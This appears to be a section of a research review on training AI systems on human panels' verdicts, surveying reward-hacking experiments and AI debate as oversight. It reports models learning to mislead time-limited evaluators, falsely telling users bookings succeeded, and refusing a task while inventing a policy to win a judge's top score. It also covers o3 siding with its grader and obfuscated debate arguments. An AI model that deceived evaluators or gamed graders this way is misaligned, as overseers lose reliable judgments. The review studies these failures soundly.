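On the other hand, almost everyone in these experiments faced the AI alone, often for a quarter of an hour or less. They had no experts to ask, no time to check what they read, and no fellow panellist to point out a missing premise. A weekend of deliberation might cancel out much of the influence an AI gains from training. To find out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on panels' verdicts, leave another copy without that training, and have both defend sound and flawed essays to new panels. If training raised the scores of the flawed essays as much as those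 of the sound ones, the AI would have learned to sway panels whether or not an essay was sound.

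## Training experiments with systems rewarded for human or model approval

The closest evidence on how training on panels' verdicts would change an AI comes from experiments that rewarded quicker approval, from people who had only a few minutes to judge, simulated users or other models. In most of these experiments, researchers could also measure the quality of the answers, and approval often rose when quality didn't.

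### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of roughly 4,000 words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged whether the answers and programs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

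The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. They trained one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. They gave a reward for programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
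|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments with no time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three conditions. In the Chatbot Arena condition it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since there were only two possible answers.

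The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented more plausible evidence, picked out misleading quotations and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less.

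The condition with no time limit is the most relevant to considered judgment, and it produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. The experiment doesn't show whether the unhurried judges would have made these errors too, because only people who had three minutes judged the new arguments. If the unhurried judges would have rejected those arguments, the reward model failed to predict their judgments. Either way, the result shows that developers can train a reward model on careful judgments and still end up with a system that misleads people.

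### Users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. The simulated users gave poor ratings when told about the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

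In another task, people discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. In one version, only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible, but the researchers got similar results without that hint.

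Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

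The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues also point out that targeting is harder when the AI knows nothing about its judges. An AI that talks privately to each member of a panel of twelve can flatter the most suggestible one without the others seeing it, but if it writes one essay for the whole panel, the other eleven read the same flattery.

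Something similar happened with real users after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward. Other changes may have contributed, so this is less clear evidence than an experiment.

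Models can also be trained directly to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for shifting people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Some of the fabrication was deceptive, and some came from the model's ordinary tendency to make mistakes. The best results came from starting with a stronger model, telling it which strategies to use, and rewarding how it persuaded as well as how much. This improved both behaviour and persuasiveness, so honest persuasion doesn't have to be less effective. For philosophy, someone would still have to decide which ways of persuading count as good argument.

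### Judging after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a training experiment with delayed judgment. It trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products when the customer couldn't. One assistant's reward came from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other's came from ratings given after the customer had learned more about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customer during training, and 200 people then tried the trained assistants.

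| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had learned, for example, to claim that a television had the resolution the customer wanted when it didn't.

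This is encouraging evidence for waiting before judging, but the customers also found out whether the television met their requirements. Someone who spends a weekend on the pig essays never gets a comparable answer. If the customers had only gone home and thought about the conversation, their second rating might have been no better than their first.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared language-model judges that score an answer immediately with ones that write out their reasoning first. They had a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, score many answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges of both kinds to predict its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train models that write answers, and had gpt-oss-120b score those answers.

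Writers trained with the quick judges soon earned almost perfect scores from them. Their scores from the strong judge rose at first and then collapsed. Larger quick judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Writers trained with the main reasoning judges scored well with both those judges and the strong judge, but what they wrote casts doubt on whether this was a success for slower judgment.

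One prompt asked for at least 350 words about habits a person should change to become successful. A writer refused, stating that platform policy forbade essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The strong judge accepted the policy and gave the refusal a 9. The writer used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected, and adding warnings to the judge's instructions did not stop it.

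The trick also worked on a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the small writing model 89.6% and Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 85.2%.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the judges reasoned. The table shows the length of the judges' reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words) and their agreement with the strong judge, where 100 is perfect agreement.

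| Judge's effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

The collapse was worst among writers trained with the low-effort judge, and those trained with the high-effort judge got the best scores from the strong judge. More reasoning therefore made the judges harder to exploit in ways that the strong judge would detect, but it didn't protect them from a trick that also fooled the strong judge.

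The main reasoning judges had learned by imitating the strong judge's reasoning, and this seems to have mattered. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that imitation, the writers' scores from the strong judge collapsed again. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether writers would exploit it. A quick judge given a list of criteria for each question scored 89.7 for agreement, compared with 85.9 for the small reasoning judge, but its writers still exploited it.

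People who asked for an essay and got a refusal would probably notice within seconds, so this trick poses little threat to a panel. But checking one judge with another that has the same weakness is risky for panels too. If developers trained an AI on panels that all had the same briefing, a new panel with that briefing might approve the same bad arguments, making the results look excellent.

### Learning what the grader wants

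A model may also learn something more general than a trick, such as acting on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores it in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is normally hard to tell, because if the grader rewards honesty, a model that wants a high score and a model that cares about honesty will both be honest.

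The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
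|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

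The evidence comes from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The graders in the documents were automatic, and a model might form quite different beliefs about a group of people who argue for a weekend. But the result raises the possibility that, even with perfect judges, a model that had learned to please panels might write sound essays for them and reason differently when it believed no panel would read its work. That would fall short of what Carlsmith wants, which is for AI systems to be disposed to reason well, as well as able to.

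### What a slower judge might change

With more time, evaluators could easily have avoided some of the errors in these experiments. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes, but reading the passage alone would have taken about a quarter of an hour at 250 words a minute. With an hour, the evaluators could have looked up every quotation, though they might have needed longer to catch subtle errors of reasoning.

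Quick ratings can also involve so little thought that people don't remember what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed the switch 91% of the time, and some praised features that only the rejected answer had. In Trouche and colleagues' experiment, 53% of participants noticed a similar switch, perhaps partly because they had first written down their reasoning. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, and a deliberation could easily include this step.

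There are also reasons to expect worse results. Wen and colleagues' models were small, and a stronger one might find arguments that still convince people after an hour of scrutiny. Discussion might also spread a mistake from one persuaded member to the rest of the group. The experiments don't show whether the benefits or the harms would be larger, because none of them trained a model on the verdicts of people who had deliberated.

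### A test of fast and slow judges

Researchers could train copies of the same model in different ways and compare how much approval each gains without becoming more accurate. Each verdict would average six private ratings, so that the number of judges was the same for every copy.

| Training condition | How the judges reach a verdict |
|---|---|
| Fast | Each spends three minutes alone |
| Slow, alone | Each spends an hour alone with a balanced briefing |
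| Slow, together | They spend the hour on the same briefing and a moderated discussion |
| Answer key | The model earns its reward for correct answers, without judges |

The condition with people thinking alone would show whether any benefit came from discussion or just from having time to think. The answer key would show how much the model could have improved.

The questions would need to have answers that the researchers know but the judges can't look up, and to remain difficult after an hour. Decision-theory questions with agreed answers would be suitable. The model would choose an answer and argue for it, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A separate set of philosophical essays, each in a sound version and a version with a planted flaw, would test whether the results extend to questions without an answer key.

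Each set of judges would supply verdicts to train its own reward model. After every round of training, new judges would rate the answers that this reward model scored highest, and the researchers would update the model. The researchers would also record whether the new judges agreed with its scores, to separate the model's errors in predicting verdicts from the judges' errors in deliberation.

The main measure would be

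excess approval = rise in approval − rise in correct answers

In Wen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena condition, this figure was 9.4 − (−1.8) = 11.2 points. It should stay much closer to zero for slow judges if they resist the pressure. The researchers should measure it repeatedly over a long training run, because Liu and colleagues' writers improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps before their scores jumped.

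Fresh judges of both kinds should rate the answers from every copy, since a model trained by fast judges might fool only fast ones. A different committee should brief some panels, to catch errors that the usual briefing causes. The researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by giving two copies of each finished model opposite beliefs about what panels reward. If the quality of the arguments differed greatly between the two copies, the model would have learned to please panels more than to reason well.

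The experiment would take a considerable but manageable amount of judges' time. Suppose training raises fast judges' approval rate for wrong answers by 24 percentage points, roughly as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and slow judges' rate by 12. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 520 wrong answers for each kind of judge before training and the same number afterwards. They would also need as many right answers, because otherwise judges could do well by rejecting everything. With another 900 verdicts for training, each slow condition would take about 18,000 person-hours, or nine working years, compared with 900 person-hours for the fast one. Weekend panels, at 168 person-hours per verdict, would take 500,000 person-hours, so a first experiment would have to limit deliberation to an hour.

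In a cheaper pilot, researchers could train a model on fast judgments, collect wrong answers that the fast judges approved, and give a few hundred of them, mixed with right answers, to slow panels. If the panels approved nearly as many of the wrong answers as the fast judges did, there would be little reason to pay for the full experiment. If they rejected most of them, the full experiment would still be needed to test whether training on the panels' verdicts produces arguments whose flaws the panels can't detect.

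## Debate between AI systems as a protection for human judges

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the people who approved wrong answers read arguments only from the system that had learned to win their approval, and nobody told them when a quotation was misleading. In a debate, a second AI system earns its reward by pointing out such flaws, so the judge gets help from a system about as capable as the one it criticizes.

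### The rules

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on the following game:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
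5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters never list everything that matters, such as the beaches or the weather in Alaska. Each follows the line of argument most likely to win, and a debater who abandons it, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, should lose. A short exchange between strong opponents can thus be evidence about a much larger body of argument that the judge never reads.

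The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an honest debater will beat an equally able dishonest one, and training systems to win will make them honest. Irving and colleagues regard this as a question for experiments. In a small first test, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. An honest and a dishonest program then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when the dishonest one did not have to commit to a digit.

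### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified judge, a computer program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H is this program, Alice wins a two-statement debate about a question q when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, Alice can make a statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever reply y Bob gives. Longer debates add more alternating steps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially too, and both sides play optimally, a suitable judge can decide any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

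Counting the prime numbers below 2^100 shows how this works. There are about 10^30 numbers to check, far too many for the judge. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then divide that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

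The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the designers have chosen a judging program to suit the problem. If the judge were a person, perfect play would select the answer that this person would favour after hearing the best possible objections and replies. That answer would reflect an idealized form of the person's judgment, but the theorem gives no reason to think it would be correct.

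The assumption about computing power matters even for questions with definite answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed versions that need only a polynomial number. But in these versions a debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the advantage of a short debate.

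### Flaws that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which.

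Suppose the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range in two. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible final ranges, and if only one contains a factor, an opponent who guesses which half to pursue each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim. An honest argument of the same length would look nearly the same, because every step the judge checked would also be true.

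Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust such arguments. They took the problem seriously because it kept appearing when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater would choose a subclaim that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong, then argue that it supported their answer. After several such steps, the debater was either defending something true or had accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. The honest debater could often see that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the bad step.

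The panel member who feels on Saturday morning that the first pig essay is wrong, but can't yet say why, is in this position. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Their knowledge may come from experience and from concepts the layperson lacks. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when people must be able to judge every step.

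Barnes and Christiano had more success with evasive debaters, who make a vague statement early on and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can later question a copy that has not seen the rest of the debate. Philosophers often argue about what an earlier claim meant, so this would be useful even if it doesn't solve the larger problem.

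### Prover and estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The procedure is as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator states how probable it is that the answer is right.
2. The prover divides the argument into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
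4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn.
5. At the lowest level, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

At each level, the prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it predicted wrongly. Larger errors bring larger gains or losses.

Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 otherwise, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator therefore only needs to know how likely each subclaim is to be false.

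Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover without using vastly more computing power than the prover. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten, so each step has to divide the argument into only a few parts.

An honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It must know the right answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be connected in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is never more than

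ρ × ε

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. Even if the errors always occur together in the most damaging way, the conclusion is at most four times as likely to be wrong as each favourable study, so ρ is 4.

A chain of reasoning that fails if any premise fails is much less stable. With six premises, ρ is 6, so premises that are each 95% certain could leave a 30% chance that the conclusion doesn't follow. Many philosophical arguments are chains like this. When an honest prover has no stable argument, the estimator can defeat a correct one by doubting several premises a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable, because people should distrust an argument that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. The protocol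 would then be safe but would reject some good philosophical arguments.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. The theorem guarantees the honest prover at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels and the last round is worth up to 1. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is about 0.0002, which real training might not distinguish from noise. The paper's history is another reason for caution. Its first version defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers found the mistake and fixed it for the July 2026 revision, which they joined as co-authors.

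### Experiments with hidden texts

The early experiments mostly asked people to choose between a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about long stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit from showing people one argument for each answer (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They also found no benefit when they added a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). These judges could look at the story themselves for up to five minutes.

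Later researchers gave the story only to the debaters, who could show the judges short quotations that the judges knew to be genuine. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mainly used experienced human debaters, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer and the judge can ask questions.

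| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy with debate | With one-sided advice | With no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Five minutes | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Quotations only | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
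| Khan and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Quotations only | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers assigned to argue for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When judges of debates between humans got the answer wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had stopped after one round in 25%. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these mistakes.

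Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result came from making their models more persuasive, by generating up to 16 arguments and choosing the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. Judges became less accurate when a single adviser did this but more accurate when both debaters did, because having the right answer was a bigger advantage for more persuasive debaters. This is the opposite of what happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators. But Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on genuine quotations, since a debater who could make up passages could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

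Hiding a text is also an artificial way to make a judge less able than the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate gave better results than one-sided advice on all of them. Compared with leaving the judge to answer alone, debate gave better results on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, but helped only a little or not at all on the others.

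One-sided advice is an easy standard for debate to beat when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions other researchers' criticism of this comparison, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the problem themselves. They therefore also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as an AI in training would. The judge then believed the adviser equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

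### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people already have opinions about public health, while few have any about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. GPT-4o argued either both sides or one randomly assigned side, with access to reference sources. Carro and colleagues tested people on ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief. Their debaters had no text hidden from the judges.

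| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by 7 points. They emphasise a 15-point advantage for mainstream judges, but that figure compares debate with one-sided advice, and about half of it arose because the advice made those judges perform worse. When an adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about half the time.

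The rise in Carro and colleagues' study, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is larger but harder to interpret. If the debates had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, more than half of the improvement. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. A separate group improved from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, and scored 62% after discussing it with other people for no more than ten minutes.

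Results for model judges conflict. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, which was higher than the human judges' accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Developers who replace a human panel with a model to save money therefore can't assume that debate will protect the model's judgments.

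### Training on debates

Nearly all these experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained on the judge's verdicts, so they couldn't show whether debate still protects judges when debaters are trained to win their approval. Research from 2026 has started to test this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared the scores a weaker judge would give in training after a debate, after one-sided advice, and after seeing the answer alone, and found that debate helped. The critic in these debates acted more like someone checking the answer than an advocate forced to oppose it.

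*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate, with AI feedback as the reward. These models exploited the judge less than models given standard training. But Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge still learned to exploit the judge, even though the training raised accuracy on mathematics.

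A growing gap in ability between the judge and the AI system is also a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### Whether lying is still harder

In all the experiments where debate worked well, the honest side could show the judge evidence, such as a quotation or a cited study. That evidence may account for most of the honest side's advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims without an opponent. When people weren't confident beforehand, arguments for false claims persuaded them as well as arguments for true ones. Arguments for false claims were less effective only when people were already confident of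 the truth, and few people judging an essay on Newcomb's problem will have that confidence.

An opponent can expose a contradiction or an undefended premise by quoting the essay. But if a debater falsely claims that a pig's pain matters only a tenth as much as a human's, the opponent has no outside authority to check the claim with. Either debater can offer comparisons and ask what the judge thinks of them. Irving and colleagues themselves remark that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

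When a question has no known correct answer, lying can be defined as arguing against one's own belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied this definition to subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. If this holds in general, debate would favour sincere arguments, but that helps only to the extent that the models' beliefs are good. The judge in the study was also a language model, and its own prior beliefs strongly affected its verdicts.

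*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) had models debate free will, rights for AI and the genetic modification of future generations before an AI adjudicator. It tracked how the models' positions changed and how strong their theses were, but these measurements don't show whether the positions improved.

### When both sides are defensible

Even for the story questions, Michael and colleagues' debaters considered the official answer completely arguable in about 10% of cases. The participants then had to work out what the question's author had in mind. A philosophical question has no author with an answer in mind, so the judge has to decide what counts as winning. Michael and colleagues warn that a debater could exploit this by persuading the judge to accept a framing that favours its side.

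Barnes and Christiano have judges decide which answer is better, not which is true. This makes more sense for philosophy, but a winner-takes-all reward still requires a winner when two essays are equally good. In the earlier notation, where a score is the quality q of an answer plus the judges' error e, the verdict depends on

(q_A − q_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If the essays are equally good, only the difference in errors is left, so training would reward whichever debater was better at steering the judge.

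Irving and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: let the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the opposite. Two equally good essays would both get 0. Graded scores would also discourage misleading tactics, because a debater who is losing an all-or-nothing contest has little to lose by trying them.

A debater can also argue that nobody can settle the question. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge considers decisive. Irving and colleagues recognise that debate would be useless if arguing for ignorance always won. Philosophy seems especially vulnerable to this, since sceptics have had more than two thousand years to develop arguments that we can't know anything about ethics. A judge would have to insist on reasons specific to the question, such as that two named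 considerations conflict and neither essay gives a way to weigh them.

### A bias that the debaters share with the judge

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. Competition between debaters reduces this problem only if the judge can change their mind. Suppose a judge who has heard the best case for each of two answers still picks the popular one 60% of the time, although the other is better. If Bob defends the popular answer, Alice wins 40% of the time by defending the better one and 50% by joining Bob. If Bob defends the better answer, Alice wins 50% of the time by joining him and 60% by defending the popular one. Whatever Bob does, Alice wins more often by defending the popular answer, and the same is true for Bob. Both learn to defend it, and the judge no longer hears a case for the better answer.

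If the judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, training pushes both debaters toward that answer. A judge's slight preference can therefore lead the debaters to agree almost every time, whether the preferred answer is right or wrong. This makes average accuracy misleading. A judge who is right 70% of the time after debate might be right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions and only 40% of the time on the rest, where the debaters would learn to give the wrong answer. Most experiments don't show this effect because the researchers assign the debaters' sides.

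Debaters may also share the judge's blind spots. Two copies of a model trained on human writing will tend to overlook the same assumptions, and rewarding them for exposing flaws doesn't help with flaws they can't detect. Agreement between different models isn't strong evidence that they're right. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models that debated everyday moral dilemmas and reached consensus also came to appeal to more similar values. They may have converged because one model identified something important, or because they adapted to each other.

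Debate may work better when the judges are more varied. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates they had read. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). When the panel mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. The results from the uniform panels are evidence against the idea that truth has a natural advantage in argument, though these judges were following instructions to hold particular beliefs.

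### Debating the pig essays

Suppose Alice defends the essay that supports experiments on pigs and Bob defends the one that opposes most of them. Bob quotes the first essay's comparison with bacon and points out that the essay never argues that eating pigs is acceptable. The panel can check this by rereading the essay, so it learns in a few minutes what it didn't notice on its own until Saturday afternoon.

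The debate then turns to comparing pigs with human infants. Alice argues that humans owe each other special loyalty, and Bob asks whether this would also justify experiments on strangers from another country. Each reply raises another comparison, and none reduces the dispute to a fact the panel can look up. The prover–estimator protocol wouldn't help, because it ends by asking people for the judgment they find difficult, which is how much a pig's suffering matters. Debate would be more reliable if the panel scored whether each essay answers its strongest objection, rather than which conclusion is right.

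Bob might also never mention the hidden premise. Suppose objecting to the premise persuades 80% of people who already doubt that eating pigs is acceptable, but only 20% of everyone else, who find the objection preachy. A less important objection about experimental design persuades 40% of both groups. If 5% of the panel have doubts about eating pigs, the objection to the premise persuades 23% of the panel, and training teaches Bob to talk about experimental design. If half the panel have doubts, the objection to the premise persuades 50%, and training teaches Bob to raise it.
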